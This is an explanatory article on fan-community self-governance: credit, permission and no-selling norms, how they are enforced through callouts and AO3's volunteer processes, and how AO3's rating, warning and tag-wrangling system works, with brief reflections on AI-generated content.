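# How fan communities govern themselves, and what that shows about norms for AI-generated content

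## What are fan communities, and what does it mean for them to govern themselves?

Fan communities are groups of people who share an enthusiasm for a story, a game, a band or a celebrity, and who often make creative works based on it for one another. They write new cases for Sherlock Holmes, draw the crew of the Enterprise, or cut television footage to music. Since the 1960s these groups have worked out rules about who deserves credit, which stories need a warning label and when a fan should ask permission. They have mostly enforced those rules themselves, through reputation and criticism, with little help from courts. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, now gives them and many other online groups something new to make rules about.

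### Fanworks and where fans put them

A fanwork is a story, picture, video or recording that fans make from an existing work or about a public figure. Fan fiction is the written kind. In *Transformative Works*, the legal scholars Betsy Rosenblatt and Rebecca Tushnet define fanworks as "new creative works based on existing media". Fanlore, an encyclopedia that fans write about their own history, also defines them by their audience, as works that fans generally make for other fans. This matters for rules because someone who writes for other fans wants their attention and good opinion, which those fans can withhold.

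Most people who make fanworks are amateurs who publish under pseudonyms, and most are women. In *Star Trek* fandom, where the modern form took shape, women made up 83 percent of fan fiction authors by 1970 and 90 percent by 1973. Fans published the first *Star Trek* fanzine, a home-made magazine called *Spockanalia*, in 1967. Editors mailed such magazines or sold them at conventions for roughly what they cost to print. The legal scholar Yin Harn Lee notes that fanworks were then mostly prose and hand-drawn art on paper, and that cheap production tools later let fans make music, video and games as well.

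A newcomer to fanzines usually had to meet other fans before she could read much of what they wrote. The internet made this less necessary. Mailing lists and small hand-kept archives came first, and in 1998 FanFiction.Net began letting anyone post a story from any fandom (the fans of one particular source) without an introduction. During the 2000s a good deal of fan conversation moved to LiveJournal, a blogging service with group journals. It later spread to Tumblr, where users repost each other's posts on their own blogs, and to Wattpad, a commercial story-sharing app. Companies owned these newer sites, and fans more than once lost work because of the owners' decisions.

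### An archive that fans own

Those losses, and a start-up's attempt to make money from fan fiction, persuaded some fans to build their own site. In 2007 the novelist and fan writer Naomi Novik called for "An Archive of One's Own", after Virginia Woolf's essay. The same year fans founded the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), a non-profit whose stated aims include protecting fanworks "from commercial exploitation and legal challenge" (*About the OTW*). Its main project, the Archive of Our Own (AO3), opened to the public in November 2009 with 347 users and 6,598 works. AO3 passed 11 million registered users in June 2026, according to the OTW's *AO3 News* (2026). By September it held about 18.5 million works from some 82,900 fandoms. A security incident took it offline on October 29, 2026, and it returned with limited functions on November 15.

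Donors fund the OTW. It accepts no paid advertising and does not sell users' data, according to its statement *What We Believe*. Its 2026 budget gives AO3 about $850,000, or 71.2 percent of all spending, and more than half of that is for new database servers. A fundraising drive in April 2026 aimed for $150,000 and raised $362,171 from 9,702 people. Volunteers do nearly all the work. The OTW had 1,037 of them in June 2026, and it took on its first long-term contractor to work on AO3's code only that spring.

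The OTW also has a formal government. Anyone who gives $10 becomes a member for a year and can vote for the board of directors. Participation is low for a site of this size. The 2026 election was uncontested, with three candidates for four open seats.

### What a norm is

Nobody voted on most of the rules that fan writers encounter. One such rule is that a fan who builds on another fan's work should name that fan. People learn it by watching others, and they mostly follow it. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a precise account of how a rule like that can hold.

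On Bicchieri's account, a rule is a social norm in a group when enough members know that it exists and which situations it covers, and prefer to follow it provided that they have two expectations about the others. A member has an empirical expectation when she believes that enough others follow the rule, and a normative expectation when she believes that enough others think she ought to follow it. For some members these expectations are sufficient. Others comply only if they also think that they may face informal penalties for breaking the norm, such as gossip, open criticism or exclusion.

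Suppose an artist on Tumblr draws a character in a costume that another fan designed. She has seen hundreds of posts that credit the designer, so she expects others to do it. She also believes that her followers think she should, and she may have watched them turn on someone who did not. In *Imagined Policies*, a talk that draws on interviews with 33 fan creators and remixers, the information scientist Casey Fiesler quotes one who tells people who post others' work without credit, "I will publicly shame you". So the artist names the designer. If she moved to a site where nobody credited anyone, or where nobody minded, her reason for doing so would weaken or disappear, even if her private idea of fairness stayed the same.

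Bicchieri uses a prisoner's dilemma to show what the norm changes. Her numbers can also describe two artists who borrow from each other and must each decide whether to give credit. The payoffs stand for whatever the artists value, such as attention.

| Outcome for the first artist | Payoff | Her ranking if she is narrowly selfish | Her ranking if she follows the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give credit | 3 | Second | Best |
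| Neither gives credit | 1 | Third | Second |
| Only the other artist gives credit | 4 | Best | Third |
| Only she gives credit | 0 | Worst | Worst |

A selfish artist does better by leaving off credit whatever the other artist does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A norm follower prefers to give credit only if she expects the other artist to do the same. Among norm followers, the dilemma therefore becomes a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, and which one a community reaches depends on what its members expect of each other.

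A norm can therefore outlast people's support for it. Bicchieri points out that members may all follow a rule that most of them privately dislike, because each takes the others' compliance as a sign of support.

### Order without law

Bicchieri's account explains what keeps a norm going, but not which groups will produce useful norms in the first place. The usual starting point for that question is the work of the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who argues that close-knit groups tend to solve everyday problems with rules that leave the group as a whole better off. A group is close-knit when its members deal with each other repeatedly, hear about each other's conduct and can punish those who cheat.

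In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) tested the idea on whaling ships between about 1750 and 1870. Crews often disputed a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had killed, and one whale could be worth several times an American family's yearly income. No government or trade association set rules for these disputes. British crews off Greenland, who hunted slow right whales, held that a whale belonged to a boat as long as a line connected them. American crews often hunted sperm whales, which dive deep and break lines, and they tended to give the whale to the ship that had sunk the first harpoon, as long as its crew kept up the chase. Each rule rewarded the hardest part of the hunt and was fairly easy to apply. The whalers could enforce these rules because they came from a few small ports, visited one another's ships at sea and gossiped.

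Ellickson's better-known evidence comes from ranchers in Shasta County, California, whom he studied in *Order without Law* (1991). Reason's review of the book, *The Irrelevance of Law*, reports that neighbors there settled disputes over straying cattle among themselves and almost never went to court. The review also mentions professors who photocopy each other's articles without regard for copyright, a case much closer to fandom.

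Ellickson explained the whaling rules after the fact, and he concedes that successful predictions would have been better support. All five reported American lawsuits over whales caught at sea arose in one stretch of water, mostly in the decade when the industry began to decline. He suggests that captains who no longer expected to meet again had less reason to follow the rules. The whalers also hunted so heavily that they had to search ever more remote seas for whales, and Ellickson warns that norms that benefit one group can harm outsiders more than they help the group.

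Crediting fits his theory fairly well. A line that names a source takes almost no effort to write, and where nobody earns money, recognition is much of what a fan gets in return for her work. It is harder to say whether fans are close-knit. Eleven million account holders are not, but the readers of one small fandom, who see the same thirty pseudonyms every week, plausibly are.

### Four sources of rules

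Norms are only one of the things that govern what a fan can do. Fiesler separates three sources of rules (law, site policy and community norms) and shows that they can disagree about a single act. Suppose a fan wants to rewrite another fan's story from a different character's point of view:

- **Law.** US copyright law has an exception called fair use, which allows some copying and adaptation without permission. Where it applies, the second fan need not ask.
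- **Site policy.** The rules of the site may tell her to follow the first author's wishes when she knows them.
- **Norm.** Among many fans, she should not do it at all without explicit permission.

The strictest of these rules has no formal authority behind it. Policies and norms can overlap, since fans who run a site often write their customs into its rules. The Silmarillion Writers' Guild, an archive for Tolkien fans, bans plagiarism outright and describes decades of debate over the etiquette of making art or recordings from another fan's story. Unlike norms, policies also have people assigned to enforce them. On AO3, a volunteer committee called Policy & Abuse handles complaints about violations of the terms of service. It received about 47,500 complaints in 2025, according to the OTW's February 2026 newsletter, and 36 percent concerned posts that were not fanworks.

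Software design is a fourth source, which Fiesler does not list. AO3's archive lock setting shows a work only to logged-in users, so a writer who turns it on does not have to persuade other visitors to stay away. Design can also shape how people enforce other rules. In February 2026, AO3's coders capped how many times users can report the same comment to Policy & Abuse.

### Where the state comes in

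The common claim that fans govern themselves without the state is close to true of how they deal with one another. If a writer passes off someone else's story as her own, other fans will object long before a lawyer gets involved. But the law influences how fans deal with copyright owners and with hosts, the people or companies who run the sites where fans publish, even when no one goes to court.

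Tushnet (2013), who also acts for AO3, concluded that US courts would treat most fan fiction as fair use. This is a prediction, and it applies only to the US. Courts weigh several factors, including how much of the original the new work uses, and the OTW argues that most fanworks use relatively little. Copyright owners have sometimes acted without waiting for a ruling. In 1981 Lucasfilm told the publishers of *Star Wars* fanzines that they could continue if they left out pornography, as Sheridan Macy recounts in *Fandom's lighthouse in a sea of censorship*. Later, Tushnet writes, owners sent fan websites so many letters threatening lawsuits that an anti-censorship site gave fan fiction its own section.

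Online, copyright holders usually put pressure on the host. They can send a takedown notice, a formal request to remove a copy, and under US law a host that complies promptly keeps its protection from liability for what users upload. The easiest course for the host is therefore to remove the work before checking whether it infringes. One maker of fan videos told Fiesler that YouTube had taken down her work although she was sure it was lawful, and that she now posts to a personal journal where fewer people will see it.

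AO3 exists partly to be a host that does not give in so easily, but it is still subject to governments. Its policy is to accept any fictional fanwork that is legal to post in the United States, so US law limits what it hosts. The OTW keeps part of its reserves for legal emergencies. In June 2026 it signed a letter against the NO FAKES Act, a US bill on digital replicas of real people that it thinks could harm fan artists. Russia blocked the site in 2023 after AO3 left up 16 works that the country's media regulator wanted deleted.

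Outside pressure can also weaken a community's own rules. Fiesler cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom for the finding that groups tend to form norms when nobody monitors them from outside and don't need them when monitoring is strong. When monitoring is mild, people break rules more.

Generative AI strains these arrangements in two ways. A fan can now post an AI-generated story without saying so, and readers may be unable to tell. Bicchieri suspects that norms about private conduct can survive a lot of secret rule-breaking, then decay very quickly once people learn how common it is. A company that copies an archive to train its models, on the other hand, does not need fans' good opinion and will not hear their gossip. Can rules that developed among people who expected to meet again govern such fans or such companies?

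## How did fans settle on rules about credit, permission and not selling?

Fan writers and artists often say that they should credit their sources, ask before building on another fan's work, and not sell fan fiction. All three rules depart from US copyright law in some way, and fans who follow them often can't say where they came from. Much of the detailed evidence about these rules comes from interviews conducted by Fiesler and her doctoral adviser, Amy Bruckman.

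### The interviews

They began by interviewing 11 people who made remixes or fanworks, and published the results in 2014 as *Remixers' Understandings of Fair Use Online*. Fiesler didn't mention "fair use" until the end of each interview, so that people would explain in their own terms what they thought they could and couldn't do.

Fiesler's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Copyright in Online Creative Communities* (2015), describes a larger round of interviews that followed. She and a research assistant posted invitations in the forums of creative sites, with the moderators' agreement, and on Tumblr under tags such as "fan fiction". Some participants also referred others. The researchers interviewed 20 people aged 19 to 39, all but two of whom lived in the United States. The interviews lasted about an hour each, 12 over Skype and 8 by instant message, and each participant received a $6 gift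 card. They asked about copyright and about any "unwritten rules" people followed. The two researchers then read the transcripts separately and compared the themes they had found.

Fifteen of the 20 belonged to fandom. The other five remixed videogame music, and their attitudes differed enough that Fiesler analyzed them separately. *Creativity, Copyright, and Close-Knit Communities* (Fiesler and Bruckman, 2019) covers only the 15 fans. The 33 interviewees Fiesler mentioned in her 2015 talk also include the five musicians and the 11 people from the other round. That leaves two whom Fiesler does not account for.

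### Credit, permission and money

Fans credit studios and one another differently. Most interviewees thought that a story about the Avengers needs no note naming Marvel, because every reader knows. Credit to another fan has to be explicit, usually with a link. On Tumblr, reblogging a picture keeps it attached to the artist's own post, while saving it and posting a new copy detaches it. Many users consider reposting a kind of plagiarism, even if the person never claims to have drawn the picture.

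According to Fansplaining's *How U.S. Copyright Law Fails Fan Creators*, US copyright law almost never requires credit, and naming the author is not a defense against a claim of infringement.

All ten interviewees who gave an opinion about building on another fan's story said you should ask first. The rule mostly applies within a single medium. Drawing a scene from someone's story is a compliment as long as the artist names the writer, but a fan who wants to write a sequel should ask. Makers of fanvids, which set clips from a show to a song, may even expect another fan to ask before using the same song for the same show, though neither of them owns the song.

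Professional authors get less deference. Anne Rice and George R. R. Martin have both objected publicly to fan fiction, and eight of the ten interviewees who discussed such objections thought that fans needn't respect them. Some obeyed anyway because they feared the authors' lawyers. FanFiction.Net refuses stories based on the work of authors who object, while AO3 accepts them. Tushnet attributes FanFiction.Net's refusal to legal caution more than to any norm that fans hold.

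AO3 also rejects the distinction between fans and professionals when it comes to sequels. In AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025), the volunteers who enforce its terms explain that they apply one standard to both. A story that adds enough of its own needs nobody's permission, whoever wrote the original. Audio readings and translations do need it, because US law treats them as derivative works. So a fan can keep every rule of the site and still offend the writer she admires:

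| What a fan wants to make | Custom among fans | AO3's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A story about a studio's characters | No need to ask | No permission needed |
| A drawing of a scene from another fan's story | Credit the writer | No permission needed |
| A sequel to another fan's story | Ask first | No permission needed |
| An audio reading of another fan's story | Ask first | Permission needed |

The rule against selling is the strictest, but it is inconsistent. All 12 interviewees with strong views on it rejected selling fan fiction, but ten of them accepted selling fan art. Several noticed the inconsistency as they spoke. To explain it, some guessed that drawing takes more work, and others that a written story is closer to the original. Fiesler thinks a court is unlikely to treat the two media differently as a matter of course.

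Writers can raise money for charity by auctioning a promise to write a story, because they don't keep the proceeds. Asking for money for oneself is less accepted. One interviewee remembered a writer who came under fierce attack for asking readers for donations to replace a stolen laptop. Fans also argue about authors who change the characters' names in their fan fiction and publish it, as happened with *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which began as *Twilight* fan fiction. The published novel probably didn't infringe copyright, but it bothered some interviewees that the author had given the story to other fans and then taken it back to sell.

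Not all fans accept the rule against selling. In *Conceptualizing Copy/Rights* (2015), Katherine Morrissey describes fans who claim a right to profit from their own labor. She also doubts that "fandom" was ever one community with one set of customs.

### Why fans ask each other but not the studios

Some interviewees called this a double standard. One, whom Fiesler calls Patricia, defended it because the studios "got paid and we're all working for free". Her argument rests on a gift economy, in which people give their work away and receive attention and thanks in return. *Payment in Credit* (Tushnet, 2007) makes the same point from a legal perspective, observing that fans treat credit as a substitute for both payment and control. On this view, a studio loses little when a fan borrows its characters, but an unpaid writer loses the only reward she was going to get when someone else makes her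 storyline popular. This happened to a friend of Patricia's, who was less upset about the copying than about the other person getting the admiration.

Fans adopted the rule against selling mainly because they feared lawsuits, since many believe that not charging keeps them safe. The same fear may discourage them from asking studios for permission, because a request would draw attention to their work. Some interviewees said that fans should avoid showing their work to copyright owners at all. Licenses for millions of amateur stories would also cost more than anyone would pay, whereas asking another fan takes one message. The Organization for Transformative Works argues that fans who don't sell don't legally need licenses.

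Gift exchange cannot be the whole explanation, though. On Tushnet's account, crediting the first author should be enough when a fan writes an unauthorized sequel. The permission rule also gives that author a veto, which fans deny to Anne Rice. The most convincing defense of the veto is concern for people with little power. Patricia described an invented character as part of the person who made it. Fans who record audio readings argue more concretely, as one did on Tumblr in 2021, that a recording is a copy of somebody's story with her name on it, so it can affect her privacy in a way that a new story about Captain Kirk cannot affect a studio's.

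### How the rules took shape

Fiesler hoped her interviewees would tell her how these rules began, but they mostly couldn't. One said of the difference between art and fiction, "I think it's something the community has decided." Any account of the rules' origins therefore has to be pieced together from what people remember and from research on other groups.

The rules probably began as a response to legal uncertainty. US courts decide fair use case by case, and disputes between fans and media companies seldom reach trial, so fans had few rulings to go by. Tushnet writes that they tended to see their legal status as marginal and, at best, tolerated. If one writer sells her *Star Wars* novel and Lucasfilm notices, other writers may worry that they are next. Fiesler cites research by the psychologists Michael Hogg and Scott Reid, who found that norms tend to be stronger in groups whose existence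 or values are under threat.

People then learned the rules from public rows, and much of what they learned seems to have come from a handful of scandals. Several interviewees told the same story about a writer who, years earlier, had copied from other people's work. Patricia knew it although she had not been in those fandoms at the time. Fiesler notes in *Everything I Needed to Know* (2018) that she had already cited some of her interviewees' cases in a 2008 law article, where she proposed that other sites copy fandom's example.

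Newcomers mostly learned by watching. One interviewee read Tumblr for about a year before opening an account, and by then she knew how people used tags and what got them into trouble. Others copied what they saw, including the disclaimer that writers used to put at the top of a story ("I don't own these characters"). They looked especially to well-known fans and to people who had been there since a show's first seasons. When groups moved from fanzines to mailing lists, then to LiveJournal and Tumblr, they brought their customs and adapted them. The strict rule about reposting art is largely specific to Tumblr, a site built around sharing other people's posts.

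Fans eventually wrote some customs down. One television fandom compiled a manual for newcomers, with suggested wording for disclaimers. AO3's founders built the credit rule into the posting form, which has a field for naming the work that inspired a new one.

Ostrom's point about mild outside monitoring implies that fans should break rules often, because copyright law is enforced against them unevenly. Fiesler argues that fandom avoided this because its members share a long history and a strong sense of identity. The musicians, five people from one site, also valued credit, but they spoke less about community and expected moderators to deal with offenders. That sample is too small to settle whether Fiesler is right.

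### Putting permission in writing

The permission rule is hard on shy people. Fans who record stories aloud, known as podfic, often dread being turned down, and some authors dread having to answer. Fanlore's *Podfic Permission* traces how fans got round this. In 1984 a fan wrote to a fanzine that she had been taping stories for a friend with poor sight, and asked when friendly sharing became piracy. Two issues later the writer and editor Susan Garrett replied by giving everyone permission to tape her amateur stories for disabled fans.

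That was an early blanket statement, a notice that grants or refuses permission before anyone asks. The idea spread after podfic (recorded readings of fan fiction) took off in the mid-2000s on LiveJournal, where groups were still trying out different rules. In 2006, if an author complained that a reader hadn't asked permission, one group gave the reader about 24 hours to ask before removing the recording. In 2007, another group only encouraged asking, but it required credit and deleted recordings if the author objected.

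From 2010, podfic makers kept lists of authors who had given everyone permission in advance, and campaigned for more to do so. Fans still submit names through a shared spreadsheet, which now has nearly 2,500 rows. Its maintainers check each statement and reject those that amount to "ask first". A statement may cover remixes, sequels, art or copies on other sites, as Fanlore's *Blanket Statement* explains, and it may ask for a link or a comment in return. One author in the spreadsheet allows readings and translations but wants a message about everything else. Some statements now exclude AI voices. Fanlore's *Blanket Permission To Fanbinding* describes the same kind of statement for hand-bound books, with or without conditions.

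A statement like this lets two strangers follow a rule that used to require them to talk. It also gives AO3's volunteers definite terms to enforce. If an author allows translations that link back to her story, a translation without the link breaks the site's policy, and the volunteers can act on it.

Relying on authors' permission caused problems. In 2013 some authors who didn't want to give blanket permission complained of pressure to conform, during a quarrel that podfic makers remember as "The Summer of Podfic Hate". Authors sometimes changed their minds after a recording was out, and fans disagreed about whether it should come down. In 2021 an AO3 volunteer explained that the site would leave a recording up if its maker could prove that the author had once agreed. Permission is harder to settle when a writer "orphans" a story, which leaves it on AO3 but removes her name. This also separates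 the story from any permission on her profile, so an author who welcomed recordings can accidentally prevent them. Permission may also be impossible to get for old fanzine stories, because nobody may know how to reach the writer. One fan argued in 2010 that expecting people to ask anyway, as a courtesy, puts all of that fiction out of reach.

### From a private message to a ban

The mildest response to a breach is a private message. One interviewee said that if somebody wrote an unauthorized sequel to her story, she would write to them, "Why didn't you ask for permission? But thank you." Fiesler relates this to criminologist John Braithwaite's distinction between shaming that brings offenders back into the group and shaming that labels them as bad. Braithwaite thinks the first kind works better where people feel attached to the group. Fiesler agrees, though she also cites a study of voting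 in which shame motivated people more than pride did.

Tumblr makes it easy to call someone out publicly. A fan who spots a copied drawing can reblog it with a note saying it is stolen and a link to the real artist. Her followers see the accusation attached to the post, and some pass it on. Callouts from fans with large followings spread furthest, so well-known fans have more power to punish rule-breakers as well as more influence over the rules.

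Fans may then exclude the offender by refusing to read or share their work or talk to them, and one LiveJournal community kept a list of known plagiarists. Exclusion only works if the offender's audience cares. One interviewee recalled accused plagiarists who stayed despite other fans' efforts to drive them out, because they were popular with readers who took no part in policing.

A fan can also report copying to the host, though AO3's volunteers suggest that a polite comment to the author may be enough. According to the volunteers, a report must link both works and show what the author copied and from where. A volunteer checks the claim, which can take several months. If the claim is valid, the volunteers email the author and tell her to remove the copied material, and they may hide the work in the meantime. They delete the work if she refuses or if editing can't fix it. Repeat offenders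 face suspension and eventually a permanent ban.

Fiesler concludes that fans fear one another more than they fear copyright law. Fanvid makers are the main exception, because YouTube readily removes their work.

### What the interviews can't show

Interviews are good evidence of what people believe others expect of them, which Bicchieri calls normative expectations. When ten out of ten interviewees say that you should ask before writing a sequel, that expectation surely exists, but nobody in these studies counted how many people do ask. A habitual plagiarist is unlikely to volunteer for an hour's conversation about copying, and people who left fandom after a callout would probably not have seen the invitation.

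Memory is also a poor guide to how often something happened. Around 2010, podfic makers worried about authors withdrawing permission. One later recalled that requests to take recordings down had once come monthly. Another looked for confirmed cases and found fewer than ten, probably no more than five. The second thought the problem had seemed so big because early podfic fandom was small and close-knit. Well-known plagiarism stories could likewise make plagiarism seem more common than it was.

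AO3's complaint figures don't fill the gap. Several people may report one story, and the volunteers look only at what somebody has reported.

### Pile-ons, mistakes and bad law

The methods that make these rules effective can also be cruel. An interviewee whom Fiesler calls Victoria approved of callouts but feared that fans might "send out the pitchforks" over an honest mistake, although she thought this was rare. Fiesler saw forum users urge others to act against an offender, and Tumblr's "art theft" tag was full of requests to spread accusations. One woman went through a long quarrel because she had unknowingly made a fanvid with a song another fan had already used. She hadn't copied anyone, but she now searches YouTube before she starts a video.

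None of the studies measured how often accusations are false. The risk is clear, though, because a callout needs no proof and the accused may first learn of it from strangers. AO3's process is slower and fairer on this point. Its volunteers contact an author only after confirming a violation, and they don't discuss cases in public. They also hold that two stories may share a premise, setting and plot without either being a copy, which would defeat many complaints about stolen ideas. They ask users not to search for offenders, because duplicate reports slow their work.

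Another weakness is that some of the rules rest on mistakes about the law. In the 2014 study, fans repeatedly made two errors. They believed that a work is fair use whenever nobody makes money from it, and that giving credit helps make it fair use. Both beliefs closely resemble fandom's own rules, which fans had evidently mistaken for the law. Interviewees in the later round were sure of other limits that don't exist. One believed that a video could use no more than three minutes of a 45-minute episode, another two or three seconds. In *Understanding Copyright Law in Online Creative Communities*, Fiesler, Feuston and Bruckman (2015) analyzed public forum posts in eight communities and found that copyright was a frequent topic, largely because of the problems it caused people. Some of the answers posters received were wrong.

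These errors do harm when the site hosting fans' work has its own view of what is allowed. Every interviewee who had posted remix videos on YouTube had seen at least one flagged or removed for infringement, and according to Fiesler, none of them fought the claim. They assumed YouTube was right about the law, even when they disagreed with its policy.

The rules would not necessarily collapse if fans were better informed. Not charging does strengthen a fair use argument, so the belief exaggerates something true. Artists have also sold fan art openly for decades, yet writers have not concluded that they could safely sell their work too. Something besides fear of the law must be keeping the rule in place, most likely the gift economy.

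Fiesler and Bruckman conclude that communities do best with formal rules that support the norms they already have, instead of rules from outside. AO3's credit field is a good example. But writing a custom down can also preserve a mistake. Some sites required the "I don't own these characters" disclaimer, although it has no legal effect. AO3's founders built in the rule about credit but left out the one about asking permission before writing a sequel, which conflicts with their view that transformative work needs nobody's consent. Several of Fiesler's interviewees who posted on AO3 said they would ask anyway.

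## How does AO3's tagging system work, and do the labels do their job?

Writers on AO3 can post fiction about almost any theme as long as they label it. Each work needs a rating, at least one choice from a short list of archive warnings, a fandom and a language. Writers can also describe the work in their own words with free-text tags. Readers use the labels both to find stories and to screen them out, and one reader may search for a tag that another wants to avoid.

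### One story, from the form to the filter

Suppose a writer called Mara has finished a Sherlock Holmes story. Kidnappers take Watson, Holmes rescues him, and Watson dies of his injuries in the last chapter. Mara wants the death to come as a shock.

On the posting form she first picks a rating: General Audiences, Teen and Up Audiences, Mature, Explicit or Not Rated. If she picks nothing, the software applies Not Rated. Her story has no graphic sex or violence, so she chooses Teen. If it were rated Mature, Explicit or Not Rated, readers would have to click past a notice about adult content to open it.

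Mara then reaches the archive warnings, a field with no default, so she must choose. Four options name a kind of content: graphic depictions of violence, major character death, rape or other non-consensual sex, and sexual activity involving characters under 18. The other two are "No Archive Warnings Apply" and "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings". The death warning would give away her ending, and "No Archive Warnings Apply" would be untrue, so she selects "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings".

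AO3's free-text field, Additional Tags, is optional. Mara types "Kidnapped John Watson" and "watson please stop getting into strange cabs". If she had used generative AI, she could say so here. Her story goes online as soon as she posts it. Nobody at AO3 reads it first, and the software doesn't compare the labels with the text.

Volunteers called tag wranglers look after AO3's tags, each in fandoms they have chosen. The first time someone uses a tag, it appears in a queue for that fandom's wranglers. They can make it canonical, so that it becomes a standard form and appears in menus and filters, or link it to an existing canonical tag as a synonym. In AO3's own example, "Slow Burn" with a heart emoji is a synonym of plain "Slow Burn". Wranglers can also put a narrow tag under a broader one. Filtering for the broad tag then also finds works with the narrow one, but not the reverse.

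AO3's *Wrangling Guidelines* tell wranglers to ask, before linking two tags, whether people looking for one would always want the other. Suppose they have already put "Kidnapped John Watson" under "Kidnapping". The joke about cabs is harder, and a wrangler would probably leave it unlinked, since somebody looking for kidnappings may not want every story with a suspicious cab in it. Mara doesn't need to do anything in either case, and the site still shows her tags as she typed them.

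Three readers browse the Sherlock Holmes stories. Ana dislikes kidnapping plots and excludes "Kidnapping", so the link removes Mara's story from her list. If Mara had used only the joke tag, Ana would still see it. Bea recently lost her husband and excludes "Major Character Death". She still sees the story because she didn't also exclude the opt-out label. Cleo hates spoilers and has set her account to hide warnings, so she opens the story knowing only that it has a Teen rating.

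AO3 can't save a reader's exclusions, so Ana will have to set her filter again next time unless she bookmarks the filtered page in her browser.

How well Ana's filter works depends on how many tags the wranglers have linked. For *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem* (2023), Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues copied nearly all the public works on AO3 up to August 2021 and rebuilt the network of links between tags. Writers had used about 9.7 million different free-text tags a total of 53 million times. The network covered only a fifth of the different tags, but 77 percent of all uses. Filters therefore catch common wordings and miss many unusual ones. Ana can partly make up for this by excluding a word, which removes any story that has it in the title, tags, summary or notes at the beginning or end.

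### Consent, and why declining to warn is a warning

The custom behind AO3's tags is older than the site, and fans sum it up as "don't like, don't read". The author tells readers what a story may contain, and those who choose to read it have little ground to complain about its theme.

AO3 turned the custom into a policy it calls maximum inclusiveness, partly in response to removals on commercial sites, according to its *Terms of Service FAQ*. AO3's volunteers make no moral judgments about legal fanworks, but they do remove harassment, advertising, copied text and private information about real people. US law forbids sexual images of real children, and AO3 also bans using photographs or photorealistic pictures of people, including AI-generated ones, to illustrate stories with underage sexual content. Most of these rules protect actual people, and few concern what a story is about.

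The rule on user icons suggests that AO3 takes readers' consent seriously. Icons appear beside comments and on profiles, where readers can't filter by rating, so AO3 restricts them more tightly than pictures inside a labeled work.

The opt-out label also works as a warning, because authors have to choose an option. AO3 (2025) explained in a series of policy posts that it means "Read at your own risk!" Any of the four kinds of content may be present. If authors could leave the field blank, Bea couldn't tell a safe story from one whose author hadn't bothered to label it. Since a choice is required, she can exclude two labels and avoid both the deaths that authors disclose and those they prefer to hide.

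If Mara's story had also included a graphic fight, she could have combined labels, warning about violence and using the opt-out to cover the death. Confusingly, "No Archive Warnings Apply" can also appear alongside other labels, which then take precedence.

Cautious readers miss some harmless stories. An author may choose the opt-out because she dislikes labels or isn't sure whether a scene counts. Authors can also warn about a death when nobody dies, and volunteers never make them remove a warning, because a warning means only that a work may contain what it names. For Bea, missing one story out of millions because of an unnecessary warning is a smaller problem than opening a story that lacks a warning she needed, which could ruin her evening.

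### What volunteers check and what they leave to custom

Volunteers handle a report about a label much as they handle one about copying, but if the author doesn't fix the problem they make the change themselves:

| Label | Must the author choose? | What volunteers do if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Yes, or the software applies "Not Rated" | Change General or Teen to "Not Rated" if the work has graphic adult content |
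| Archive warning | Yes, with no default | Add the opt-out label if a required warning is missing |
| Fandom | Yes | Remove a fandom that does not feature in the work |
| Language | Yes | See that the author picks a language that the work uses |
| Relationships, characters, free-text tags | No | Nothing, unless a tag breaks another rule, such as the ban on harassment |

Suppose Mara had picked "No Archive Warnings Apply" and Bea reported her. Bea would have to point to the scene where Watson dies, since volunteers may close a report that says only that an 80,000-word story contains something bad. The volunteers would then check whether Watson has a large part in this story, regardless of his importance in Arthur Conan Doyle's books, and whether he is dead at the end. Mara would not need a warning if a later chapter brought him back, but she would if he returned only in a sequel.

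Volunteers would end up adding the opt-out label, which reveals nothing about Watson, but wouldn't delete the story. They rarely penalize authors over labels unless an author undoes their changes or keeps mislabeling works.

AO3 leaves much of its labeling to custom. Volunteers won't settle disputes over whether a story is General or Teen, or Mature or Explicit, and the FAQ suggests that authors think about community norms instead. Custom also covers kidnapping tags, so if Mara hadn't mentioned the kidnapping, Ana could politely ask her to add a tag, and Mara could refuse. AO3's founders chose four required warnings as a compromise between what users most wanted to know about and what a small group of volunteers could enforce consistently.

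### How often authors use the warnings

A fan statistician's count, *[Fandom stats] Warnings on AO3* (2013), found at least one of the four specific warnings on 9.4 percent of works. Death was the most common and rape the least. Readers pointed out that AO3's form at the time had the opt-out ticked by default, so some authors may have opted out by accident.

The computer scientists Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues made the next large count in *Trigger Warnings* (2023). They found the violence warning on 571,525 of 7,866,512 works, or about 7 percent. Of the works without that warning, authors had marked some 4.4 million as needing no warning. The rest must carry the opt-out or one of the other three warnings. This count and the previous one measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether authors have become more careful.

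Free-text tags add many warnings. Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues drew up 36 types of warning from the guidelines of eight universities and matched AO3's tags to them. They found that roughly 3.1 million of 7.9 million works, or about 40 percent, had at least one, although they give the share as half in their introduction. Both figures need caution because one of the 36 types is pornography. Of the 1.1 million labeled works they kept for experiments, 616,971 had tags of that type. Authors often list several sexual practices on the same story, and many are presumably advertising it rather than warning readers.

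The types that universities group under discrimination are rare. Racism appears on well under 1 percent of those 1.1 million works.

### Do the labels match the stories?

Checking AO3's labels directly would mean having people read a random sample of stories and compare each with its labels. The computational studies check them indirectly, by testing whether software can predict an author's warning from the story's text.

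For their violence study, Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues drew 10,000 stories with the violence warning and 10,000 whose writers had said that no warning applied. They did this three times, using different criteria, and trained three kinds of classifier on each set. The F1 scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.89. F1 combines the share of labeled stories a classifier finds with the share of the stories it flags that have the label, and a perfect score is 1. The simplest classifier, which uses only the words and word pairs in a story, did best. It relied on words such as "blood", "dead" and "screams" for violence and on "kiss" and "teasing" for its absence.

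So authors' use of the warning broadly matches what their stories contain. When the program and the author disagree, either could be wrong. A story may describe a massacre without any of the usual words, or the author may have forgotten the label. Such a program also couldn't reliably check the whole archive, because half of the test stories had the warning, whereas very few stories on AO3 do. If one story in ten had it, and the best program made errors at the same rates as on the random sample, about six in ten of the stories it flagged would not have the warning.

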